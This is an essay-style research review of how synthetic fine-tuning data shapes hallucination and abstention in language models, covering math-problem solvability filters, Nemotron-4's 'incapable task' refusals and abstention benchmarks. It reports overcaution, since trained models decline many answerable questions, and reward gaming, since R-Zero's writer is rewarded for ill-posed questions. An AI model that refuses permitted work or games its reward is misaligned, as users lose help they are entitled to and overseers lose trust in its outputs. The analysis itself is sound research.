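Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also cause it to make errors about facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other previously known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy held steady.

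To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes lowered it by at most four. They argue that a habit of answering regardless of knowledge can't explain this difference, because both students had practised it equally. They attribute the drop to interference: the model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece.

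The evidence for interference is strong, but it does not count against the blind-guess explanation. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, whereas Kang and colleagues study questions the model could never answer. A student could have both problems. Interference also makes confabulated data look more harmful, because a teacher that invents a museum, a minister or a news story gives it a realistic name.

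They repeated the test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca. The student's accuracy on facts it had known fell 7.4 points from its peak, though the experiment does not separate the effect of Alpaca's confabulations from that of its true but new facts. Updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between words, limited the fall to 0.9 points, but response quality also improved somewhat less.

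Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a change inside the network that may connect the two accounts. They invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a year of birth, and controlled which facts the model had already learned. After training on unknown facts, the model attended less to the person's name when it produced the answer, which brought the answer closer to a blind guess.

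Their most practical result is that even a small number of unknown facts did serious damage when they made up all the training examples about one attribute. The same number did much less harm when the training data also included known examples of that attribute. By analogy, a dataset in which every bare web address comes with an invented summary could be worse than its overall error rate suggests, because it gives the student no example of an address handled properly.

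The simplest rival explanation is that models already confabulate before fine-tuning. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's Phi-4 would almost never admit ignorance without special training. Asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player, it made up a plausible answer. If this is the default, bad instruction data may only preserve an existing behavior.

Kang's three TriviaQA students all started from the same pretrained model, so their differences must come from fine-tuning. But the results do not show that the student trained only on correct answers guessed more than it would have before fine-tuning. Removing bad examples may not be enough to produce abstention. Becker and colleagues tested a method that deletes claims to which the student assigns a low probability and trains on the rest. It raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 45.1%,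 but the student refused only three of the 500 requests, compared with four after ordinary training.

Microsoft dealt with this by adding abstentions to Phi-4's training data. It paired trivia questions with the correct answer if Phi-4 usually got them right and with a refusal if it usually got them wrong. It also paired all deliberately bogus questions with refusals. This follows the same rule as Kang's second student, with unanswerable questions added.

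*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained models to refuse questions they had answered wrongly, using 1,000 such questions and 1,000 correct answers. When the wrong answers were unrelated to what the model knew about the subject, refusal carried over well to new questions of that kind, reaching 82% for a Llama model. When the wrong answers drew on real associations, refusal carried over poorly, because the model's internal states had no common pattern for it to learn. An error of this kind would be giving the year Switzerland became a NATO partner as the year it joined.

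## Synthetic mathematics: do filters for unsolvable problems help?

If answers to impossible tasks teach a student model to confabulate, the obvious remedy is to delete those tasks before training. Mathematics is a good place to test this because developers generate problems by the million and a program can check the student's answers to the solvable ones. Whether a problem can be solved also depends only on its wording, not on whether the student has a browser or an attachment. Researchers have built several answerability filters for mathematics, and one group has measured how a simple filter affects a student.

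### How generated problems go wrong

Most methods have a model alter an existing problem. In Suggester-Editor, for example, the model proposes edits that would add reasoning steps and then makes them. *Unleashing LLM Reasoning Capability via Scalable Question Synthesis from Scratch* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces ScaleQuest, which generates problems without altering existing ones. ScaleQuest takes a model trained to solve mathematics problems and fine-tunes it on about 15,000 real problems without solutions, so that it stops after the question. It then gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes what the user might ask.

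Some of the generated problems are impossible to solve. In one, an emergency room holds 10 survivors, including 4 men and three times as many women, and the task is to find the number of children. The men and women add up to 16, so the answer would be −6. Another problem is to find how many sides a polygon has, given only that it is regular. A third is to find the sum of the first three terms of "this series", but no series is given.

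Attempts to make problems harder can also make them unsolvable. Ding and colleagues had other models rewrite questions to be either more solvable or more difficult, then trained the generator to prefer the rewritten versions. In one original problem, 15 numbers have an average of 32, and adding another number raises the average to 34. The new number is 16 × 34 − 15 × 32 = 64. In GPT-4o-mini's harder version, one of the numbers first "fluctuates to 30", and the solver must also find the standard deviation of all 16. This version can't be solved because it doesn't give the changed number's old value, and an average isn't enough to calculate a standard deviation. Ding and colleagues present this as a successful example, but a generator trained on such pairs would learn to prefer the unsolvable version.

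Contradictions seem to be more common than missing information. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to classify 1,317 invalid questions that a small model wrote for its own training. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 29% to contradictions, 27% to having no solution, 24% to ambiguity and 14% to missing information. Tests that delete a number from a sound problem, like those of Fan and colleagues, therefore cover one of the less common faults.

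### Asking one model for a yes or no

ScaleQuest's two generators wrote 2 million questions. A program dropped those with non-English characters, and Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct then checked the rest for solvability. Its prompt told it to act as a mathematics teacher and decide whether the text was a mathematics problem and whether the stated conditions were enough to solve it. The model was allowed to try solving the problem first, and it reasoned step by step before answering "Yes" or "No". A single "No" removed the question. Another model then estimated difficulty so that the pipeline could drop some of the easiest questions.

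These three steps removed 20.1%, 19.4% and 9.2% of the questions, leaving about 1 million. The percentages add up to nearly half, so they are probably shares of the original 2 million. In that case, the solvability check rejected about 24% of the questions that reached it.

The model's verdicts on solvability may be unreliable. When Ding and colleagues used the same model to rewrite questions to make them more solvable, the questions became less solvable. They infer that most of the surviving questions are solvable because nearly all received a response with a final answer, but models usually give final answers to ill-posed problems too. The paper's ablation study tests other parts of the pipeline but does not compare students trained with and without the solvability check.

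### Checking the conditions one by one

*Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides the judgement into smaller ones. In its method, MathQ-Verify, a model splits a question into "atomic conditions" (the smallest separate statements it contains) and goals (what it asks for). The model then applies five checks in order and rejects the question as soon as it fails one.

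To measure accuracy, Shen and colleagues built ValiMath, a set of 2,147 generated questions. At least two trained experts judged each question and recorded the first check it failed, if any. They accepted 1,299 and rejected 848.

| Check | A question that fails | Failures in ValiMath |
|---|---|---|
| Is it purely a mathematics question? | One that also gives the answer | 143 |
| Is the language clean? | One with a broken formula | 119 |
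| Is each condition possible on its own? | One about a shape with a negative area | 171 |
| Can all the conditions hold together? | One about a prime number divisible by 4 | 300 |
| Do the conditions determine the answer? | One asking for a triangle's area from one angle and one side | 115 |

The first two checks mostly concern presentation, and a question with a typing error may still be solvable, so up to 31% of the rejected questions may be answerable. Sampling also raised the proportion of rejected questions. Shen and colleagues estimated that fewer than 30% of their original 10,000 questions were faulty, and used a model to select a sample with more faults.

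The table compares the five checks with asking the same model whether the question is correct. A filter that accepted every question would be right 60.5% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy, one direct question | Accuracy, five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.1% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 76.0% |
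| Qwen3-235B | 69.2% | 78.2% |
| o4-mini | 73.3% | 79.2% |

The stepwise method clearly helps the stronger models but not Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small math model that often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

Even the better filters accept faulty questions and reject sound ones. With the five checks, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1,032 questions, 137 of them faulty, and rejected 404 (31%) of the sound ones. The published scores imply that o4-mini rejected only about 14% of the sound questions but accepted about 31% of the faulty ones. When Shen and colleagues required five models to agree, 54 of the 714 accepted questions were still faulty, and about half of the sound questions were rejected. Newer models would probably do better.

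Part of the improvement also has little to do with solvability. When Shen and colleagues removed one check at a time from o4-mini's pipeline, removing the language check hurt the results most. Removing the last check, which looks for missing information, slightly improved the balance between catching faulty questions and keeping sound ones. They did not train a student model on the filtered questions, so their results measure the filter's accuracy but not its usefulness for training.

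### The FLAMES experiment

In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) applied six quality-control strategies to synthetic math problems and fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, on each resulting dataset. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote 150,000 problems with the Suggester-Editor method, half based on the school problems in GSM8K and half on the competition problems in MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote three solutions to each problem. It also judged solvability for the solvability filter, using ScaleQuest's prompt.

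Each score is the average accuracy on the GSM8K and MATH tests. For the last column, Seegmiller and colleagues cut every dataset to 45,000 problems, the size of the smallest.

| Strategy | Problems kept | Score, all kept problems | Score, 45,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a problem if all three answers agree | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Solvability filter, then the solution a reward model prefers | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
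| Solvability filter, then the first solution | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| Keep a problem if at least two answers agree | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Keep everything, with the first solution | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Keep everything, with the majority answer where there is one | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

The two rows that use the first solution show the filter's effect most clearly. Filtering to 70,000 problems gave an average of 71.2, compared with 73.0 for the full 150,000, so a developer with a fixed stock of problems would have done better to keep them all. Most of the loss was on the harder test, where accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.2%.

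Much of that difference comes from the amount of data. Every student went through its dataset five times, so those with more problems also got more training. When the datasets were the same size, the scores were 69.4 with the filter and 69.6 without it. All six strategies scored within 0.7 points of each other, and on tests of 1,319 and 5,000 problems, differences of about a point could easily arise by chance. So this experiment gives no reason to expect a better score from filtering, even if a developer generated new problems to replace the rejected ones.

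One likely reason is that the filter rejects many good problems. Seegmiller and colleagues ran it on MATH500, a set of 500 human-written competition problems with known answers. The filter rejected 151 of them, or 30%. The rate rose steadily with difficulty, from 6 of the 43 easiest problems to 66 of the 134 hardest.

The model may be calling problems unsolvable when it can't solve them. That is probably not the whole explanation, because it answers about 84% of MATH problems correctly but accepted only 70% of this sample. Under the prompt, the model must also judge whether the problem is "valuable", which might lead it to reject problems for other reasons.

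Losing hard problems matters because they are especially useful for training. When Seegmiller and colleagues compared ways of generating problems, the methods designed to add complexity produced the best student models on most tests. The filter may therefore have helped by removing ill-posed problems and hurt by removing hard ones. Because these effects may have roughly cancelled out, the equal scores don't show that ill-posed problems are harmless.

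### How many of the problems were ill-posed?

The filter rejected 80,000 of the 150,000 problems, or 53%. It would be a mistake to conclude that 53% were ill-posed.

Suppose the filter removes every ill-posed problem and also 30% of the good ones, as it did on MATH500. The 70,000 problems it kept are 70% of the good ones, so the original 150,000 included 100,000 good problems and 50,000 ill-posed ones. Under these assumptions, only a third of the original problems were ill-posed, and 30,000 of the 80,000 rejections, more than a third, were mistakes.

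In general, let *R* be the share of all problems that the filter rejects, *d* the share of ill-posed problems it catches, and *f* the share of good problems it rejects by mistake. The ill-posed share *b* then follows from

$$R = b\,d + (1-b)\,f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b = \frac{R-f}{d-f}$$

The table gives *b* for the observed rejection rate of 53% under different assumptions.

| Good problems rejected by mistake | Filter catches 100% of ill-posed problems | Catches 80% | Catches 60% |
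|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 62% | 87% |
| 30% | 33% | 47% | 78% |
| 40% | 22% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 7% | 11% | 33% |

The estimate is very sensitive to both assumptions. If the filter rejected good synthetic problems as often as it rejected the hardest MATH500 problems, it would have removed about half of the good ones, and only around 7% of the full set would have to be ill-posed. If it rejected them only as often as the easiest MATH500 problems, the ill-posed share would be close to half.

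Neither *d* nor *f* is known for these problems. Shen and colleagues tested the same model with a different direct prompt. Their scores imply that it caught about 46% of the faulty questions and rejected 24% of the sound ones. A filter with those rates would reject no more than 46% of a dataset, even if every question were faulty. Evidently, ScaleQuest's prompt made the model stricter, the synthetic problems were harder to judge, or both.

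Estimates of how clean the filtered data were also depend on these assumptions. If the filter caught 80% of the ill-posed problems and wrongly rejected 30% of the good ones, the original set had 70,000 ill-posed problems, and the 14,000 that passed the filter made up a fifth of everything it kept. FLAMES may therefore have compared the unfiltered data with a filtered set that still contained many ill-posed problems.

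The same caution applies to newer pipelines. In *Hermes* (2026), for example, 708 of 1,141 synthetic problems passed a solvability check after rewriting. The check rejected the other 38%, but some of those may have been sound.

### What the scores leave untested

The problems in GSM8K and MATH can be answered, like most of the tasks in Self-Instruct's tests, so the FLAMES scores could not show whether models had become worse at abstaining. Elsewhere in the paper, Seegmiller and colleagues used a wider set of tests, including GSMPlus, which alters GSM8K problems. But they left out its "critical thinking" part, where the problems lack necessary information.

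Researchers could easily fill this gap by testing the students trained on filtered and unfiltered data on the GSM8K problems from which Fan and colleagues deleted a number. The student trained on filtered data might not do much better, because filtering adds no examples of abstaining. Other researchers supply such examples by deliberately training on unsolvable problems.

Ill-posed problems can also hurt performance on solvable tests, at least in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues studied R-Zero, a system in which two copies of a model train each other, one by writing questions and the other by solving them. The writer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers agree, which is meant to favour questions of medium difficulty. But ill-posed questions can also split the answers, so the writer can be rewarded for those too. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 23.5% of the questions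 invalid in the first round and 60.5% in the fifth.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of the same 1,273 questions. In the original version, 507 questions (40%) were invalid. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired those questions while trying to keep their subject and difficulty. Training on the original version raised the model's average score on seven mathematics tests only from 46.17 to 46.54, while training on the repaired version instead raised it to 49.91.

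Unlike filtering, repair keeps the dataset the same size and needn't remove the hard problems, which may explain part of the difference from FLAMES. The training methods also differ. R-Zero rewards the solver for matching its own most common answer, which is arbitrary for an ill-posed question. In supervised fine-tuning, the student copies a whole solution, and many of its steps may be sound even if the problem is ill-posed. The repair experiment is a single comparison with one small model, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have improved the questions in other ways.

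Li and colleagues also built a filter by training the solver to reject invalid questions. After ten rounds, it rejected 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set. The published scores imply that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones, which is worse than the FLAMES filter's rate on MATH500. The filter still seems to have helped, since the full system's best mathematics average over five rounds was 51.64, compared with 50.27 without the validity judgements.

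Throwing away good questions does less harm here because the writer can keep producing more. The writer also loses reward for questions the solver rejects, so the solver's judgements affect both what the writer produces and what the filter removes. The experiment does not separate these effects.

### When every sample makes the same assumption

Some pipelines compare several answers to a problem instead of asking whether it is solvable. In *SAND-Math* (Manem, Brahma and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 writes a problem and then solves it twice. The pipeline keeps the problem only if the two answers match, which the researchers call a "strong proxy for a well-posed question". About three quarters of the problems pass.

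Agreement between sampled answers can fail as a filter when the missing information has an obvious substitute. Suppose a problem gives triangle ABC an angle of 60° at A and a side AB of length 5, and asks for the area. The area also depends on AC, which the problem doesn't give. A model might assume that the triangle is equilateral and answer about 10.8. If every sample makes that assumption, the answers agree and the problem enters the training data with an apparently verified solution.

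Drawing more samples doesn't help if they share the same invented assumption. Similarly, if a model's most likely answer to a hard science problem is wrong, extra votes only reinforce it, according to *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026). Reasoning may make agreement among samples even less informative. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that one model gave 522 distinct answers on MATH-500 without reasoning and 339 with it. Those problems are solvable, but on unsolvable ones, a model whose answers vary less could also make the same invented assumption more often.

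A later step in the SAND-Math pipeline could increase the share of ill-posed problems. It keeps only problems on which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct disagrees with DeepSeek-R1's answer, on the assumption that they are difficult. If Qwen assumes a right angle at B instead of an equilateral triangle, it gets about 21.7, the two answers differ, and the pipeline keeps the ill-posed problem as a hard one.

Filtering for moderate disagreement has the opposite weakness, because it can discard sound questions that the solver answers consistently. R-Zero keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of answers agree. In the fifth round, this lowered the share of valid questions from 39.5% to 27.6%, probably because it removed many such questions. Shen and colleagues' last check is better suited to the triangle problem, since it compares the goal with the listed conditions and can reveal that they don't determine the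 length of AC.

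## Nemotron-4 340B: training on responses that say the task cannot be done

A developer can write impossible tasks on purpose, instead of removing them, and pair each one with a response that declines it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives a short recipe for this. Nemotron-4 340B is an open model with 340 billion parameters, and language models generated over 98% of its fine-tuning data. NVIDIA recommended it as a teacher for smaller models, so its behavior could also affect people who use those models.

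NVIDIA uses the term "incapable tasks" for requests the model cannot fulfill, and says it included them to prevent hallucination. People wrote a few examples by hand, and a language model prompted with these examples generated a wide range of similar requests. The developers then explicitly told the model to reject the requests and trained Nemotron-4 on the resulting pairs of requests and rejections.

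The explicit instruction matters because many teachers would otherwise summarise a page they had not opened. Under this recipe, the teacher doesn't have to detect that a task is impossible, the step where most filters fail. But the recipe also produces a rejection when the teacher accidentally writes a request the student could handle, and NVIDIA describes no check for such mistakes. One of the hand-written examples asks what happened 20 years ago on the same day. Any large model could easily answer a small variation, such as what happened on 6 June 1944, but the recipe would teach the student to decline it.

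### Six kinds of task

The first two columns are based on the report's appendix. The third is added here.

| Category | Example | What would make it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Web access | "Summarize this article", followed by the address of a news story | A browser, or the text of the article |
| Current date and time | "What noteworthy events happened 20 years ago on the same day?" | Today's date in the prompt |
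| External files, databases or software | "Extract a list of names from employee-listserv.csv" | The contents of the file |
| Images, audio or video | "Generate an image of the Golden Gate Bridge" | An image generator |
| Sampling settings | "Increase the temperature from .3 to .7" | Access to the settings |
| Transactions | "Order a large pepperoni pizza from the nearest Domino's" | An ordering tool and a means of payment |

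The temperature in the fifth row controls how randomly the model chooses words. The user or developer sets it in the software that runs the model, so a response stating that the model changed it is made up, like the Alpaca response stating that the model had enlarged a font.

The web example closely resembles Alpaca's BBC page. Its address mentions the carmaker Fisker, a warning and bankruptcy, so a model could write a believable summary from the address alone. Elsewhere in the pipeline, the teacher writes instructions such as "summarize the given text" from a document, and a template attaches the document to the instruction. Nemotron-4 was therefore trained on summary requests that include the text, which it should fulfil, and on requests that give only an address, which it should decline. That contrast should help it learn to check whether the text is there.

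All six categories depend on what the model can access. None covers ill-posed or false-premise tasks, so the recipe contains no examples like the impossible rectangle or the end of the Norwegian monarchy.

### No measured effect

NVIDIA does not report testing whether this data worked. The main round of general fine-tuning used 200,000 examples, but NVIDIA does not say how many were incapable tasks, and it did not train a comparison model without them. Its benchmarks cover conversation, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following, and nearly all of their tasks can be done.

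NVIDIA did test another specialized dataset, which teaches the model to stay on a subject when a user tries to change it. On a benchmark for this skill, Nemotron-4 scored 81.7 out of 100 at spotting distractions, compared with 67.5 for a version of GPT-4. NVIDIA could easily have built a similar test for the six categories from held-out requests.

The closest evidence comes from safety testing, in which leading questions got Nemotron-4 to give yes or no answers to impossible logic problems and to deny that some prime numbers were prime. Training on missing tools had evidently not given it a general habit of objecting to impossible tasks, though it may still have learned to decline requests that need a tool it lacks, such as the pizza order.

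### Deleting the task or deleting the non-answer

Suppose a generated dataset contains 1,000 impossible tasks, and the teacher declined 600 and confabulated on the other 400. The table shows what would remain after different kinds of cleaning, assuming the answerability filter catches 80% of the impossible tasks regardless of how the teacher responded.

| What the developer does | Declining responses | Confabulated responses | Share that decline |
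|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Deletes tasks that the filter catches | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Deletes the teacher's non-answers | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| Adds 1,000 new impossible tasks with declining responses | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

Deleting the non-answers is the worst choice, although it makes the dataset look tidier. Every impossible task that remains has a confident answer, so a student model that imitates the data learns never to decline. The filter leaves the proportions unchanged but reduces the number of bad examples.

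ToolBench kept only ChatGPT's successful paths and discarded the non-answers. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl et al., 2024) reports that the makers of some public datasets of general instructions also filter out refusals, to produce models that refuse less than commercial ones do. They are presumably targeting mainly safety refusals, but a search for phrases like "I'm sorry, but I can't" would also delete a response explaining that the user forgot to attach a picture.

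Adding responses that decline the task, as NVIDIA did, leaves the 400 confabulated responses in the data. Those could undo much of the benefit, as happened when Becker and colleagues mixed refusals with many claims the student model had not learned. The added responses must also be paired with the right tasks, as Kang and colleagues showed with a random-label control. A developer would therefore do best to remove the confabulated responses first and then add ones that decline.

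### Declining responses in public datasets

Von Recum and colleagues studied the refusals in public training data. They distinguish requests that a model should not fulfil, such as one for a counterfeit ID, from requests that it cannot fulfil. They divide the second group into eight categories.

| Category | Example of a request |
|---|---|
| Modalities | "Play a song for me." |
| Skill level | "Multiply 987654 by 123456." |
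| Knowledge cutoff | "Who won the 2025 World Series?" |
| Unknown information | "What was the color of Alexander the Great's eyes?" |
| Training data limits | The exact model number of a particular 2016 laptop |
| Missing context | "Find the nearest restaurant." |
| Missing identity | "Which sports team do you support?" |
| Invalid premise | "Who is the Pope of Maxvorstadt?" |

Maxvorstadt is a district of Munich, and the model response to that example corrects the premise. The "modalities" category covers every channel through which a model interacts with the world, so most of Nemotron-4's six categories would fit inside it. The other rows include several problems that NVIDIA left out.

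The researchers began with a small set of known refusals and used software to search for responses with similar meanings. A language model checked the results. GPT-4o then suggested categories, and one of eight annotators confirmed or corrected them. This produced 8,650 annotated examples. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, supplied the most, with 4,894. OpenOrca, a large set of generated instruction data, supplied 1,315, and Alpaca supplied 120.

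These counts show that several popular datasets contain responses that decline the task, but not how common such responses are. For Alpaca, 120 out of 52,000 is about 0.2%, but that figure mixes both groups of refusals and depends on how long the search ran and which refusals it started from. An unbiased estimate would require several people to label a large random sample, which von Recum and colleagues considered infeasible.

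Four people independently labelled a subset of 501 examples, and all four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases. The researchers had deliberately included unusual examples, which lowered agreement. Models also often declined in one short sentence without giving a reason, so the annotators had to guess it from the request. Such responses are probably weak training data too, because they never name the missing file or the false premise.

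The group also trained a small program to classify refusals. It matched the annotators' majority choice 52% of the time, about as often as the best language model the group tried, and cost about half a cent per thousand examples, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o. It is too inaccurate for deciding what to do with individual examples, but a developer could use it to estimate roughly what a model would learn to decline from a large dataset.

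### What abstention training costs

The usual worry about training on responses that decline a task is over-abstention, where the model also declines tasks it could do. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, measured this with questions about Minecraft. The answers to 700 questions appear in a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki. Another 300 questions concern features that the wiki covered only later, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides. Models receive five passages from the old copy and may also use their own knowledge. When asked about the later features, they should say that they lack the information.

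Most of the 27 models in the main comparison are general-purpose. The researchers also tested three small models that other groups had trained to abstain. Preference training had taught two of these, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, to answer only from documents and otherwise abstain. The table compares them with the models they were made from. Attempt rates marked "about" are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

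| Model | Correctly abstains | Attempts answerable questions | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 57.4% |

Both trained models abstained on almost 90% of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined more than half of the answerable ones. Accuracy on the questions they attempted hardly changed, though it should have risen clearly if they had mainly declined questions they would have got wrong.

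A model can raise its abstention rate just by declining more often, so it helps to ask what random declining would achieve. Suppose the original 3B model declined questions at random until it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. It would keep its existing correct abstentions and gain a share of the rest:

$$35.7\% + 64.3\% \times \left(1 - \frac{43.6}{97.6}\right) \approx 71\%$$

Trust-Align 3B reached 89.3%, about 18 points higher than declining at random would give. For the 7B model, declining at random would give about 81%, and the trained model scored only about nine points higher. Both models learned something about which questions to decline, but much of the improvement came from declining more questions of every kind.

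The 395 questions that Trust-Align 3B declined unnecessarily were not especially hard. The general-purpose models averaged 65.7% on them, compared with 68.5% on all 700. The original 3B model would have earned 43.2% of the marks on them, so the training lost the equivalent of about 170 correct answers.

The ratio of correct to unnecessary abstentions would be worse in ordinary use, because unanswerable questions are usually a smaller share of what users ask than of this test. If 50 of every 1,000 questions were unanswerable and the model's abstention rates stayed the same, Trust-Align 3B would abstain correctly about 45 times and unnecessarily about 536 times.

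The test does not match what Trust-Align was trained for, because Thakur and colleagues also accept answers from a model's own knowledge. A model that relies strictly on documents should decline whenever the search misses the right passage. But the search found that passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so missing passages justify declining only about a tenth of them. Some of the remaining gap could come from questions that require an inference from the passage, if the model treats that inference as going beyond the document.

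A prompt can have a similar effect without training. The researchers took an instruction from another benchmark that tells models to answer only from the supplied text. With this instruction, nine configurations of ordinary models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Each model saw a single passage, which was the right one less than half the time, so in many of these abstentions the model was simply following the instruction. A developer can remove the instruction when the application doesn't need it, unlike a habit the model learned in training.

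These results come from preference training, so they cannot show how much over-abstention supervised fine-tuning on Nemotron-4's data would cause. Becker and colleagues' method and supervised fine-tuning on When2Call both caused over-abstention, but to very different degrees.

### Better trade-offs

The third model in the test, Abstain-R1 3B, did much better. It had been trained with reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and explain what was missing. It abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. But much of the improvement came from its prompt. With the same prompt, the original Qwen model abstained on 75.7% and attempted 75.9%. The training therefore raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts on answerable questions by about three, which is a good trade-off.

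Thakur and colleagues conclude that abstention training moves models along the existing trade-off rather than beyond it. Moving beyond it is a demanding standard, because the best results in their comparison come from much larger models. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model, abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions while attempting 95.7% of the others. A high abstention rate evidently doesn't require over-abstention, at least for a larger model.

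Supplying information can also improve both rates at once. Across 40 configurations of the general-purpose models, adding the five passages raised average correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% and attempts at answerable questions from 90.6% to 97.3%. Developers may therefore find some of the abstention they try to teach easier to get by giving the model relevant documents, even if they don't contain the answer.

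Choosing training examples more carefully is another option. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, start from R-Tuning, an earlier method that assigns "I don't know" to the questions a model got wrong, much as Microsoft did for Phi-4. This mislabels some questions, because a model may guess correctly or may know the answer but write it in a form the grader rejects. Training then rewards a lucky guess in the first case and teaches the model to deny something it knows in the second.

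Their method, GeoDe, first trains a simple classifier to predict from the model's hidden state whether it will answer correctly. If **x** is the hidden state, and **w** and *b* are the classifier's learned parameters, the boundary between "will answer correctly" and "will not" lies where **w**ᵀ**x** + *b* = 0. The distance of a question from that boundary is

$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b|}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert_2}$$

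A small distance means the classifier could easily have put the question on the other side of the boundary. GeoDe discards the three quarters of questions nearest the boundary. It fine-tunes the model on the rest, using the correct answer as the target for questions on one side and "I don't know" for those on the other.

An and colleagues score the result with a reliability measure from 0 to 100. It combines how well a model answers questions it originally got right with how well it abstains on those it got wrong, and it penalises unnecessary abstentions. They trained two models on TriviaQA and tested them on it and three other datasets. The table gives the results for the version of GeoDe that uses the hidden state from before the model starts to answer.

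| Test questions | Llama 3 8B: R-Tuning → GeoDe | Qwen3-8B: R-Tuning → GeoDe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 77.6 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 58.7 → 64.0 | 58.7 → 61.6 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 63.5 → 68.3 | 59.3 → 59.8 |
| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 25.4 → 30.7 | 21.0 → 21.7 |

The gains for Llama are modest but consistent. On TriviaQA, its scores for answering and abstaining both rose, which suggests an improvement beyond a change in how often it abstains. Qwen's result on SciQ looks more like a trade-off, since its answering score fell from 86.5 to 81.8 while its abstention score rose from 45.1 to 47.2.

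All these questions have answers, so the experiment does not test tasks that are impossible because the model lacks a browser or a file. The idea could still be useful for data about such tasks. A model without web access clearly can't summarise a page it hasn't opened, but some of Nemotron-4's other examples are borderline. For instance, a text model can't generate a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, but it could write code that draws the bridge. Leaving out borderline requests would avoid teaching the student to decline tasks it could partly do.

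### When the disclaimer becomes false

"I cannot browse the internet" is a correct response from a model without a browser, but a false statement once a developer connects one.

The model may keep making the statement, because fine-tuning teaches it to associate responses with prompts. If every training prompt that contains a web address leads to a disclaimer and none lists a browser, the address alone is enough to predict the disclaimer, and nothing in the data teaches the model that a browser would change the response. If a later prompt mentions an available browser, the model must override what it learned from these examples. Strong training on tool use could make it do so, but a few function-calling examples on unrelated subjects might not.

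Old data can also give a new model false beliefs about itself. For the World Series question, von Recum and colleagues show a model responding, "I cannot provide information about events that occurred after my last update in 2023." Abstaining was appropriate when they published the example in 2024. If a student model whose training data runs into 2026 repeated the sentence, it would be wrong about its own knowledge and would withhold an answer it probably has. Similarly, the model in their multiplication example declines because the numbers are too large, but with a calculator it could easily find the product, 121,931,812,224.

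One way to prevent this is to include the same request twice, once with the tool and once without it. The student then has to look at the list of tools, since the wording of the request no longer predicts the response. NVIDIA also trained Nemotron-4 on function calls, but it took them from a separate public dataset and doesn't describe pairing requests in this way.

The wording of the abstention also matters. "This message contains the article's address but not its text" is true of the conversation, so the user knows what to paste in. "I cannot read web pages" is a claim about the model that may become false. Models make a similar mistake when they treat the limits of their knowledge as facts about the world. When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B responded that it was not a recognised item and would provide zero armour points. The game had added the item after the date of the wiki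 copy, and it provides four points.

Anyone updating old abstention data has to decide which responses are still correct for the new model. The explanation of why the impossible rectangle has no diagonal can stay, but the pizza request needs a new response if the model can now place orders. This matters a great deal for the model that NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes, because its post-training concentrates on tool use and on completing long tasks independently. NVIDIA has released the data from that training, so developers who reuse it can search for capability disclaimers and check them against the tools their own model will have.

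## Reinforcement learning with impossible tasks: the SUM experiment and GPT-5

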